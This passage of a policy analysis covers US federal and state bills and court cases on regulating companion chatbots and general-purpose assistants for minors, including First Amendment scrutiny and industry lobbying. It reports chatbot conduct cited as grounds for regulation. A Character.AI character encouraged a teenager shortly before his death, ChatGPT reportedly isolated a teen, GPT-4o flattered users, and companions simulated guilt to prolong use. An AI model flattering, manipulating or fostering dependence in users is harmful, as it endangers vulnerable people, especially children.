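| CHATBOT Act (Senate) | Advanced by the Commerce Committee on 5 August | Yes | Unclear |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (Senate) | Advanced by the Commerce Committee on 5 August | Yes | Yes |
| SAFE KIDS Act (Senate) | Introduced in June | Yes | Yes |
| CHAT Act 2.0 (Senate) | Introduced in July | Unclear | Unclear |

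The KIDS Act, a package of child-safety bills, has gone furthest. The House passed it 267 to 117, according to the law firm Pillsbury. One part, the SAFE BOTs Act, covers chatbots. According to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026), its March version would require providers to tell minors that the chatbot is an AI, advise a break after three hours and keep the chatbot from posing as a doctor or therapist. The March committee text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a chatbot broadly enough to include a general-purpose assistant.

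Senators disagreed with the House about whether the package sets only a minimum for state laws. In Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell argued that the package's language would have prevented landmark cases against social media companies. Representative Frank Pallone replied that it was written to let states pass stronger laws. The text mostly supports Pallone. According to the Congressional Research Service, it expressly preserves product liability law and state laws that give minors "greater protection". New York's and California's rules for children would very likely survive it.

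In May, the Judiciary Committee reported a version of the GUARD Act that replaces the bill's original purpose-based test with a behaviour-based one (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026). A chatbot counts as an AI companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also meets one of two conditions. The first is that it shows persistent affection or engages with the user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

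The study assistant whose user talks about a breakup every night could easily meet the first of these conditions. If it did, the company would have to freeze every existing account until the user proved they were an adult, and then bar minors altogether. A company could avoid this by giving minors a version that steers away from emotional conversation, but a 15-year-old who mentioned self-harm to a homework helper might then get a colder reply than the situation called for.

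The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that the committee's vote was unanimous and that civil liberties groups found the bill's language too broad. The digital rights group EFF argued that the definitions could cover ChatGPT and even search summaries. Its criticism seems to concern the original text, which required age checks for every chatbot. The amended bill requires them only for companion chatbots, though every public chatbot would still have to identify itself as an AI.

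Among the bills that clearly cover assistants, the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) imposes the widest set of duties. It applies to almost any chatbot that accepts open-ended questions, and treats every user as a child until the provider verifies otherwise. It also requires annual audits and, for children, a notice every 30 minutes. Its limits on relational behaviour have a drafting problem. The bill prohibits output that would lead a child to think the chatbot is human, "including" output that promotes isolation or emotional reliance. A company could argue that a chatbot is allowed to encourage reliance if it openly says it is an AI, since no child would then mistake it for a person.

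The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as introduced in April by Senator Ted Cruz and three colleagues, covers services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot. The legislative tracker Legis1 gives ChatGPT and Claude as examples. Children under 13 would need a family account, and teenagers would need a parent's consent. Parents with a family account could read the full record of a child's conversations. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that the bill would make platforms collect more sensitive data and restrict what young people can read and ask. Cruz's summary, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, doesn't mention the bill's effect on state laws.

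The committee advanced Senator Ed Markey's bill the same day. The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) is a substitute text, which the committee then amended further. It lists "general purpose AI chatbots" among the types of chatbot that national health surveys should ask about, so the bill is evidently meant to cover them. The substitute also bars an assistant from messaging a minor first and from using anything it learned in an earlier session. A session ends after 12 hours without a message from the minor, or after three days, though a parent can extend it to as long as 30 days. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) welcomed the bill but noted that the committee had removed parents' right to sue.

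Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced the CHAT Act 2.0 on 30 July. According to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), the bill would set separate standards for educational, companion and health chatbots. A general-purpose assistant can fill all three roles for the same user, so the bill's effect on such assistants would depend on whether it classifies products or conversations.

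Even a federal floor can cause disputes, because a law can protect users in one way and expose them in another. The GUARD Act, the SAFE KIDS Act and Markey's substitute all preserve state laws "at least as protective" of chatbot users. Markey's substitute expressly does not require age verification, while California's SB 1119 makes age checks hard to avoid. A company might therefore argue that the state law protects children's safety better but users' privacy worse. A court would probably uphold the California rule, because the company could obey both laws.

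### The White House and the September draft

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and consider withholding some broadband funding from states that have them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order called for a draft federal statute that would override state AI laws.

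That draft was not supposed to override otherwise lawful child-safety laws, but this exception limits only what the administration may ask Congress to pass. It doesn't stop the task force from suing. It also does little to protect rules meant for adults, such as Washington's requirement that a chatbot never claim to be human. Still, a lawsuit against a law named after a dead teenager would be politically awkward, and child safety is one of the few AI topics on which both parties have repeatedly voted together.

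The House left AI pre-emption out of the KIDS Act, but Senate Republicans were expected to take it up, according to POLITICO's *Kids safety package wins House approval*, which called pre-emption a major priority for Silicon Valley. Zweifel-Keegan's *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* suggested that the White House may have backed the package in exchange for later support on pre-emption.

In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also require developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block unsafe releases. The negotiators had not yet published any text.

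The override's effect on companion chatbot laws would depend on which state laws it covers. If it covers only laws on catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons, the chatbot laws would be unaffected. If it covers all state laws on the most advanced models, it could exempt ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from the companion rules but not small companion apps that use weaker models. That would unintentionally restore the distinction between companions and assistants.

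Supporters of a single national standard reasonably complain that a company operating in New York and California may need two age checks and two sets of memory rules for the same teenager. Opponents reply that Congress has discussed children's online safety for years without passing much, while states have acted within months. A federal ceiling on state rules would be easier to defend if it imposed duties as strong as the ones it removed. The September draft, at least as Stan describes it, imposes no duties concerning emotional dependence.

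### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

A court that hears a First Amendment challenge has to decide whether the law restricts speech at all. The best-known ruling on that question for chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The Character.AI character he talked to most was based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, shortly before his death he told it he could come home to it right then, and it answered, "please do, my sweet king". Garcia's claims included wrongful death, negligence, defective design and deceptive practices. She also sued Google, which had employed the company's founders and licensed its technology.

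The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the chatbot's replies were protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because the companies hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

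The ruling decided less than many reports suggested. Conway left room to reconsider, and one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. Character.AI and Google then agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with several other families' suits, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Character.AI's later bankruptcy doesn't change the ruling's status.

On the merits, appeal courts are unlikely to leave chatbot output wholly unprotected by the First Amendment, because a state could then forbid an assistant from criticising its governor. The better argument for regulation applies only to some output, such as a companion telling a lonely teenager that it will be sad if they leave. No person has chosen to express that thought, and the sentence works more like a feature that keeps the user in the app.

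Software has no constitutional rights, so the next question is whose speech its replies are. They could be the company's, since developers decide what character their assistant should have, and the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform can be expressing itself when it curates other people's posts. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether the same holds when a company hands such choices to an AI. OpenAI said the flattery in its April 2025 update was unintended, which makes it hard to call that flattery OpenAI's message. A company that claims every reply as its own speech may also find it harder to deny responsibility when a reply hurts someone.

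The speech right could instead be the user's, since people have a right to receive information as well as to speak. Conway allowed Character.AI to rely on its users' rights. This is the stronger argument for a general-purpose assistant, because someone who asks it about an illness or an election has a clear interest in the answer, regardless of who its author is.

### From content and design to the level of scrutiny

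If a law restricts speech, the outcome depends largely on how closely the court examines it. Courts usually apply *strict scrutiny* to a rule that depends on what the words mean. Most laws fail this test, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Courts may apply *intermediate scrutiny* to a rule that applies whatever the words mean. The Congressional Research Service describes this test as requiring an important interest and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary. Some rules on how a product works restrict no speech, so a state needs only a rational reason for them.

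A statute doesn't necessarily get the easier treatment just because it uses the word "design". Arkansas banned social media companies from using designs, algorithms or features that they know can cause certain harms. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that a federal judge blocked the law in December 2025 because it probably prohibited too much protected speech. New York also calls its twelve prohibited outputs "features", but several of them are types of sentences.

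The leading case on age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which a trade group for the adult industry challenged a Texas law that requires a website to check ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in June 2025. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that intermediate scrutiny was enough because minors have no right to see such material and the law burdens adults only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because adults do have a right to the material and the law singles it out by its content.

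The ruling helps a state that requires proof of age for erotic role-play. It helps much less if the state requires proof of age for an assistant that mostly explains algebra, which minors have a right to learn about. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have applied strict scrutiny to limits on minors' access to online platforms when the material isn't obscene. Texas is testing how far *Paxton* extends with a law on age checks in app stores. According to the *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026), filed at the Supreme Court in June, a trial judge blocked the law before the appeal court intervened in Texas's favour.

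New York and California have a better argument than a state that locks people out, because they let an adult who refuses an age check keep using the assistant, with some features missing or with time limits. The strength of that argument depends on what the adult loses. Losing compliments matters little, but California's two-hour limit could interrupt a day's work.

### Which duties look safest for an assistant

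No challenge to a companion chatbot law appears to have been widely reported in 2026. The closest lawsuits concern social media and app stores. A challenge may come soon, because trade groups often sue shortly before a law takes effect, and New York's law for minors and laws in several other states take effect in January.

A notice that the study assistant is an AI would be the easiest duty to defend. Courts allow states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A company could call constant repetition too burdensome, but could hardly say that about one line at the start of a chat. Warnings about harm are harder to defend. *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that a judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked a Colorado rule requiring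 social media companies to tell minors about the supposed health effects of using them. California's SB 243, as passed, includes a milder warning that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors, and a company could object to it for the same reason.

Crisis protocols also look fairly safe from a court challenge. A hotline number is factual, and few state interests are more compelling than preventing suicide. The accompanying bans on what a chatbot can say about suicide need more careful drafting, at least for adults. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it. A state might therefore find it easier to stop an assistant from giving a particular user a suicide method than to stop it from discussing suicide in general.

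California's time limits and its default ban on push notifications apply whatever the conversation is about, so the state can present them as neutral rules on design. A 2025 ruling helps its case, because a federal appeal court let California enforce most of its law on addictive social media feeds for minors. It is less clear that the duty to assess risks to children would survive a challenge. In 2024 the same court found that an earlier California law probably violated the First Amendment by making companies report their opinions on whether their content might harm children. SB 1119's duty concerns harm from the product, which is easier to defend, but an assistant's main product is text, so assessing the product may still mean assessing content.

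New York's limits on opinions and flattery are the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. If a 16-year-old asks the study assistant whether *The Great Gatsby* is overrated, a reply that begins "I think it deserves its reputation" may break the rule against personal opinions, whereas a list of critics' views would not. Because the violation depends entirely on what the reply expresses, courts seem likely to apply strict scrutiny. The state would then have to explain why protecting teenagers from emotional dependence requires prohibiting an ordinary answer about a novel.

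It would also need evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies showed only a correlation between games and aggression. Research on chatbots has a similar weakness. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows that flattering advice makes people trust a model more, but not that the occasional compliment harms a child.

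New York would reply that it is regulating a product that keeps children using it by imitating friendship, and that children can't judge the imitation as adults can. This argument is strongest for the rule against claiming to be human or to feel human emotions. Such claims are false statements about what the company is selling, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. A company would still say that a child who asks an assistant to play a sad dragon isn't misled. California's ban on "excessive" and "disproportionate" praise is easier to defend than New York's ban on any flattery, though it also restricts speech based on its content.

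A wide definition makes these problems worse. A rule against expressing affection restricts much of what a romance app produces but very little legitimate tutoring. A rule against opinions restricts thousands of harmless answers if it applies to every general-purpose assistant, and courts consider those answers when they decide whether a law prohibits too much. A legislature could restrict less speech by limiting such a rule to conversations in which the assistant acts as a companion. But whether the law applied would then depend on what the assistant says, and a company would argue that this alone calls for strict scrutiny.

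## Does regulating by product category miss relational behaviour in general assistants?

Regulating by product category misses relational behaviour in general assistants if the category depends on what a company designs or markets a chatbot for. New York's 2025 companion law probably doesn't apply to an assistant sold for study and coding, even if a user confides in it every night. A wider definition fixes that, but duties written with an AI girlfriend in mind may suit a homework helper badly. Child-safety groups and industry often argue as if the gap in coverage and the poorly suited duties were the same problem.

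### The case for covering assistants

Supporters of covering general-purpose assistants point to the harm these products can do. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, says in *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than AI companions, and that the general ones "can produce the same types of harm". The fact sheet backed the bill that became New York's S9051-B. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, said legislators had to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, who had confided in ChatGPT rather than a companion app.

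There is decent evidence that general-purpose assistants can do harm similar to that done by companion chatbots. If the Raines' account of the chat logs is right, ChatGPT isolated a teenager much as a companion app might. Nobody knows how often this happens. That uncertainty matters more for a two-hour daily limit, which would interrupt people who only want help with their code, than for a crisis protocol, which most users never notice.

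Common Sense Media also suggests that assistants pose a distinct risk. It says that children who use a chatbot for schoolwork and later turn to personal subjects are more likely to take its replies as advice from a trusted friend. The group cites no study for this, though it is plausible, because a child who has had a year of correct answers about fractions may well trust the same chatbot about a falling-out with a friend. The forum posts about romances that began with practical tasks show that people move from one kind of use to the other, but not that doing so makes them more trusting.

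Another argument for coverage is that users can form relationships with products that aren't sold as companions. This is true, but it also gives companies a defence. If an adult writes a boyfriend's personality into ChatGPT's custom instructions, OpenAI can fairly say that the user chose the relationship. But OpenAI trains the model, so it influences whether the boyfriend accepts "good night" or pleads with the user to keep talking.

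A company's intentions may not matter much to the user. In March 2026, Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth-led advocacy group, submitted testimony on SB 3001, a Hawaii bill on conversational AI services (Hawaii State Department of Education et al., 2026). He wanted legislators to borrow and widen limits from another bill, HB 1782, which prohibited manipulative techniques "intended to" foster emotional dependency in minors. Tobin proposed covering techniques that "would reasonably" foster it, because a developer might make a chatbot overly friendly while trying to make it helpful. The flattering version of GPT-4o seems to be an example.

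Companies can also find out about these relationships. In the same set of testimony, Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a Seattle non-profit, cited an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The figure depends on how OpenAI detects attachment, but by publishing it, the company acknowledged that some users are attached.

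Supporters of coverage also worry that a purpose-based test rewards companies for relabelling a product instead of changing it. *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025), published by the law firm Crowell & Moring before the governor signed SB 243, told companies to consider limiting what their chatbots do or "clearly documenting" that their main purpose is customer service or technical support. Such a document could help a lot under New York's 2025 law, whose exemption depends on design and marketing, but it wouldn't help much in California, where the exception depends on how people use the chatbot.

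Relabelling has limits, since an app that sells virtual girlfriends couldn't call itself a productivity tool for long without losing its customers. It is a bigger worry for a product that already does many things, because its maker only has to choose which uses to advertise. Neither Common Sense Media nor the New York sponsors name a company that has escaped a companion law by relabelling, though the oldest of these laws is barely a year old. Regulation can also make labels more accurate, as when ByteDance sent users of Doubao's characters to a separate companion app.

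The privacy group EPIC has written a model bill for legislators, the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, which is meant to protect users of every chatbot, not only companions. It treats chatbots as products and holds their makers responsible for harm, like the maker of a faulty airbag. This avoids disputes over what counts as a companion, but someone still has to decide what makes a conversation defective.

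### The case for leaving them out

As opponents point out, most people use assistants for something other than company. Relationships and personal reflection account for about 2% of messages, according to OpenAI's own figures. This low share is a good reason to be careful with duties that burden every user, such as age checks, but not to drop a duty that affects users only when they seem to be in danger.

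They also argue that broad rules burden tools for study, work and accessibility. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the Business Council, New York State's employers' lobby, cites a school district's reading assistant and a university's research tool for high-school students. The Business Council adds that students from poorer families, who may use AI in place of a private tutor, would lose the most if companies withdrew these tools. In Hawaii, the trade group NetChoice made a similar complaint about medical triage, legal self-help and accessibility tools.

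Some of these burdens are real. Under S9051-B's limits on memory, a blind 16-year-old who asked an assistant to describe every image in detail would probably have to repeat the request every day.

The Business Council overstates its case when it says the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, because a company can offer children an assistant without the prohibited features. But a small company may not be able to do that. Aidgentic, a firm that builds AI tools for small businesses, told Hawaii's legislature that it has no technical way to guarantee what another company's model will say. A supplier of school software in that position might stop serving children.

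The bill's supporters also value these tools. The NAACP's New York conference praised chatbots as learning supports when no teacher or parent is available, while backing limits on how they behave (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*). The burden on study tools is therefore mostly a side effect of how legislators wrote the duties.

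Vague terms may also discourage ordinary helpfulness. The Business Council raised the fair example of a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer", which could count as both an opinion and flattery. Its claim that a ban on unprompted emotional questions would catch "How can I help you today?" is much weaker, because that question isn't about emotions.

Hawaii's attorney general raised the same concern about vagueness, which is more persuasive coming from the office that would enforce the law. In February testimony collected in *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026), the office noted that SB 3001 didn't define "statements that simulate emotional dependence". It recommended deleting the restriction on such statements, along with related restrictions, and adding a narrower rule against posing as a human during a crisis.

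Some evidence suggests that companies respond to vague rules by restricting their products. Crowell & Moring's advice included limiting what chatbots do, and Chinese companies removed practical agents along with virtual lovers, though they also had business reasons. But vagueness comes from how legislators describe the conduct, not from which products they cover, so a rule covering every assistant could still be precise.

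The remaining argument is that broad laws divert attention from the riskiest products. The wireless trade group CTIA asked Hawaii to focus on chatbots that children are likely to encounter and that are likely to discuss the topics that worry legislators. Tobin, who wanted a much stricter bill, also asked for a separate definition of companion systems because their core function is to create the illusion of a bond. Enforcers have limited resources. Hawaii's consumer-protection office, for example, asked for money to hire a technologist to explain how these systems work.

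The best support for this argument is that audits under California's SB 1119 won't at first cover most specialist companion apps. But this is because of the law's revenue threshold, which a legislature could change without exempting any assistant.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, favours narrower laws. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) recommends clear definitions with exemptions, and an optional signal that parents could set on a child's device. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, time limits and what Ambrose calls scapegoating sycophancy. The paper also argues that the response to children's one-sided attachments should start with parents.

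ITIF's approach relies on parents, who can act only on what they know. LaCasse reports that New York's governor, when signing S9051-B, shared a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he intended to harm himself. The approach also offers little to adults, who have nobody to set a signal for them.

Exemptions don't reliably protect the tools they are meant for, either. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that one chatbot may both handle customer support and answer general questions. Many bills don't make clear whether such a chatbot stays exempt if support is its primary purpose. The makers of a tutoring tool might therefore comply with the whole law to be safe.

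### What New York changed

The Business Council wrote its memo against an early draft of New York's bill. The table compares its main objections with the final text from the New York State Senate.

| Objection | Final law |
|---|---|
| Bans "I", "my" and "me" | Removed |
| Allows private lawsuits with punitive damages, and presumes causation in self-harm cases | Removed |
| Makes model developers and cloud providers liable | Removed; operators and the people who control their compliance are liable |
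| Covers research tools | Partly met; exempt if the tool can't respond on other topics |
| Defines chatbots too broadly | Remains |
| Restricts opinions, emotional questions and memory | Remains |
| Lets the attorney general add prohibited features | Remains, but only for features that simulate companionship or deceive minors |
| Has no exemption for education | Remains |
| Requires age checks for adults | Remains |
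| Gives companies no time to fix a violation before a penalty | Remains |

Industry therefore got most of what it wanted on who can sue and who is liable, but little on what an assistant may do. Without private suits, a company is less likely to face a claim over an isolated compliment from its assistant, though the attorney general can still seek penalties.

The legislature responded to the complaint about the definition mainly by renaming what the law regulates. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), an intermediate draft, would have regulated any "advanced chatbot". The final law regulates any "covered AI companion", which it defines in almost the same words. The new name makes the law sound narrower than it is. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the sponsor, also introduced the bill as a response to companion chatbots, but its definition includes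 a plain homework assistant.

At least one exception became narrower. The intermediate draft exempted systems that state and local agencies used internally, but the final text mentions only business entities. A public school district may therefore have less protection than a private company when its staff use a chatbot.

The Business Council also asked legislators to wait to see how the 2025 companion law worked, since it had been in force for less than six months. That would be sensible advice about companion apps, but the law probably doesn't cover most assistants, so waiting would have revealed little about how to regulate them.

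### Google and chatbots built into other products

One lobbying dispute concerned chatbots inside other products. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identified bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled Oregon's law. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, and some left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.

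Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said that tech lobbyists supply full bill text and use proxy groups to create an appearance of local support. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and OpenAI as members, hadn't seen a model bill but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google didn't reply to Transformer's questions about its role. The shared wording suggests a common source, but neither the wording nor Google's support proves who wrote the bills.

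In its February testimony on Hawaii's SB 3001, Google supported the bill but asked for a definition that excluded AI built into other products, such as the generative AI in Google Maps that helps people discover places and Gemini in Google Docs, which can summarise a long document. Google also wanted reminders every three hours instead of every hour, to match California and New York. It asked legislators to exclude people who use a chatbot without an account, saying companies could meet the requirements only for logged-in users. It also opposed a clause that it said would allow private lawsuits.

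The request about built-in AI is reasonable for a button that summarises a document. It is harder to justify for an open-ended chat panel in the same program, because a student can talk about a breakup there as easily as in a separate app. Excluding people without accounts would also exclude children who never sign in.

Jaisimha told legislators that the exemption in the March draft would free both Gemini and Meta AI from the bill. The claim seems too strong for Gemini, which has its own app, but more plausible for Meta AI, which people often use inside Instagram or WhatsApp. The draft was confusing because it expressly covered systems integrated into another platform, but then exempted a feature within another application "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". The quoted words could describe either the feature or the application. Hawaii's final act instead defines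 a companion much as New York's 2025 law does.

Google accepts some duties for assistants. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes federal rules to protect minors, including notices that chatbots aren't sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and a procedure that pauses the conversation and directs the user to help when self-harm comes up. Google also said in Hawaii that it had designed Gemini for under-18s to help prevent claims of sentience and simulated human-like relationships. A general-purpose assistant can evidently follow some rules on relational behaviour, although "help prevent" is much easier to meet than New York's standard, which applies "at any point" in an interaction.

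### Left out, or covered badly

Many of the Business Council's best examples are objections to particular duties. If a tutor can't say "I think you did a great job", that is a reason to rewrite the rules on opinions and flattery, but not to excuse the tutor from having a crisis protocol. Common Sense Media argues that ChatGPT can harm a child the way a companion app can. If so, that justifies covering ChatGPT, but each of New York's twelve prohibitions still needs its own justification.

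A law can also cover an assistant but barely restrict its relational behaviour. Tobin complained that Hawaii's March draft would still allow a chatbot to tell a child, "I feel things deeply, just like you do." California's SB 243 has a similar gap for adults.

Legislators are likely to hear more about duties that fit badly than about products a law leaves out. Companies complain about badly fitting duties, and in New York they won several changes. They have no reason to complain when a law leaves them out, so legislators may not notice the omission until someone dies.

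Purpose-based laws are the most likely to leave assistants out. When they apply, the duties they impose tend to suit the product, because it is a companion. New York's 2025 law and Oregon's combine purpose with behaviour and carry much the same risk of leaving assistants out, though Oregon's may cover some.

Capability-based laws rarely leave out a major assistant, but their duties may not suit it, and heavier duties do more harm when they fit badly. An adult might see an unnecessary notice under SB 243 but run into a time limit under SB 1119. S9051-B fits worst because it restricts memory and praise in conversations that have nothing to do with companionship. Colorado's law could either leave out major assistants or impose unsuitable duties on them, depending on how regulators and courts read the word "primarily".

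Behaviour-based laws can also cover too little or too much. Regulators seldom see private conversations, so they may never learn that an assistant has begun to act as a companion. If they do, the resulting restrictions can be too broad. The amended GUARD Act, for example, could force a company to bar even minors who only wanted help with algebra.

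## What would rules based on capability or behaviour require?

Capability or behaviour can determine which chatbots a law covers, what it requires, or both. Lawmakers and advocates have tried or proposed something close to each of five designs: duties for any system able to sustain a relationship, duties tied to particular features, bans on certain behaviour in any chatbot, duties that begin when a conversation becomes personal, and a general duty to assess and reduce risk.

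The most promising approach for general-purpose assistants combines a short list of banned manipulative behaviours with modest duties tied to features such as memory. Both can apply to every chatbot without subjecting coding tools to rules written for companion chatbots.

### Duties for any system able to sustain a relationship

The simplest design applies all of a law's duties to any chatbot that can sustain a relationship, as California and Washington do. The duties begin on the day of release, even if no user ever confides in the product. Some bills go further and drop the relationship requirement. Gluck and Fryc list bills in Vermont, Arizona and Massachusetts that would cover any automated system that simulates conversation, which might include a customer-service bot that only follows a script.

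A regulator needs little evidence to apply this test. An investigator can open an account, chat with the assistant over several days, and check whether it remembers earlier conversations and replies in a human-like way. The company's description of its memory feature may be enough.

A company could try to avoid the law by removing memory, so that every conversation starts afresh. But users can add memory themselves, as some of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed did by adding their own memory files to a company's official app. An app with such files could sustain a relationship even if the app alone could not, so the law would have to specify whether it applies to the app alone or to the app with users' additions.

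Rules can also exempt tools with a limited purpose. Connecticut exempts "narrow, task-specific" tools unless their main function is discussing mental health. Unlike New York's law on chatbots and minors, Connecticut's doesn't require that the tool be unable to discuss anything else, so a coding assistant might qualify even if it sometimes chats about a user's weekend.

This design works well enough for light duties such as a crisis protocol. But under it, a legislature could not impose a daily time limit on a girlfriend app without also imposing it on a coding assistant.

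### The Connecticut rule that didn't become law

Legislators can also put a capability test in the prohibition itself. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 5* (2026), a draft, would have barred operators from offering an AI companion to anyone under 18 if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion was "capable of" certain conduct. That conduct included encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from seeking help, engaging in romantic interaction, and prioritizing validation of the child's beliefs over accuracy or safety.

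This rule is not law, although several sources describe it as if it were. By 22 April 2026, a Senate amendment had replaced the whole bill. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), published in May, still describes the draft, and so do Tobey and colleagues, whose article links to it. In the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), the summary uses the phrase "capable of", but the detailed description gives the rule that replaced it.

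The draft still matters because California's legislature passed nearly the same rule in 2025. The bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of similar conduct. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), late amendments had narrowed the bill to the most harmful behaviours, but Governor Newsom still vetoed it.

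To comply with a rule like this, an operator would have to test each kind of listed conduct. Its testers would pose as children and hold long conversations, since the findings in AB 1064 state that safeguards weaken in longer chats and when a user hints at distress instead of stating it. They would also have to try role-play, repeated requests, and the same conversations with memory on and off. The operator would record the model version, the settings, the full conversations, every failure and the steps it took in response. After release, it would also have to log complaints, because each one makes the next incident easier to foresee.

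Testing cannot show that a language model is incapable of a particular reply. If 30,000 test conversations produced no failures, the operator could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below one in 10,000. Even if the tests resembled real use, an assistant that held a million conversations a day with minors could still produce almost 100 prohibited replies daily.

For this reason, DLA Piper thought the Connecticut rule might function as a ban on chatbots for minors, and noted that Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto. CCIA (2025), a technology trade group that led a coalition against AB 1064, also objected to the bill's "vague and ambiguous definitions". A court might soften the rule by asking only what the chatbot was likely to do in ordinary use, but a company couldn't count on that.

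The rule also gives companies a reason to avoid testing. If a company tests thoroughly and finds a failure, its own records prove that the harm was foreseeable. Without testing, it could still be held liable, because a court can ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen, but it would have produced less evidence against itself. A legislature could fix this by protecting companies that find a problem, record it and correct it promptly.

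The draft also had an easier loophole, an exemption for products "primarily designed" and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The study assistant from earlier sections, whose user returns every night to talk about a breakup, might have escaped the strictest capability-based prohibition in the country because of how its maker advertised it.

### What Connecticut requires instead

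The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) takes effect for companion chatbots on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Tobey and colleagues attribute wider wording about simulating conversation to Connecticut, but that wording comes from the draft.

The act very probably covers the study assistant, because using it for nightly talk about a breakup falls outside the exemption for technical assistance and education. That exemption applies only to a chatbot that people use solely for the listed purposes and that the company doesn't market as a companion.

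For users of every age, the act requires a crisis protocol, which must also detect talk of imminent physical violence. Like Washington's law, it bars the chatbot from claiming to be human. The stricter rules apply if an operator knows, or has grounds to suspect, that a user is a minor. The operator may then provide the chatbot only if it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent conduct listed in the act.

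That list still includes encouraging self-harm and engaging in romance, but it no longer includes putting validation ahead of accuracy. It adds eight manipulative techniques, such as simulating loneliness or guilt when a child tries to leave, praising the child excessively, and asking for a purchase to keep the relationship going. Each counts only if it is "intended to" extend the interaction. A company could reply that the behaviour was an unintended result of training, much as OpenAI did about the flattery in GPT-4o.

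An operator would have to run many of the same tests as under the draft, but for a different purpose. Its records would need to show which standards it followed, why they suit children, what measures it took against each kind of conduct, and whether those measures still worked after the latest model update. One bad reply wouldn't necessarily break the law. The attorney general, who alone can enforce these rules, would have to show that the operator's measures fell short of the standard.

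The act's main weakness is that it doesn't define "industry standards". If most companies do very little, an operator may comply by doing very little too. If several trade groups publish standards, an operator can choose the most lenient. The attorney general could argue that a standard the industry wrote to protect itself doesn't count, but little in the text supports that argument.

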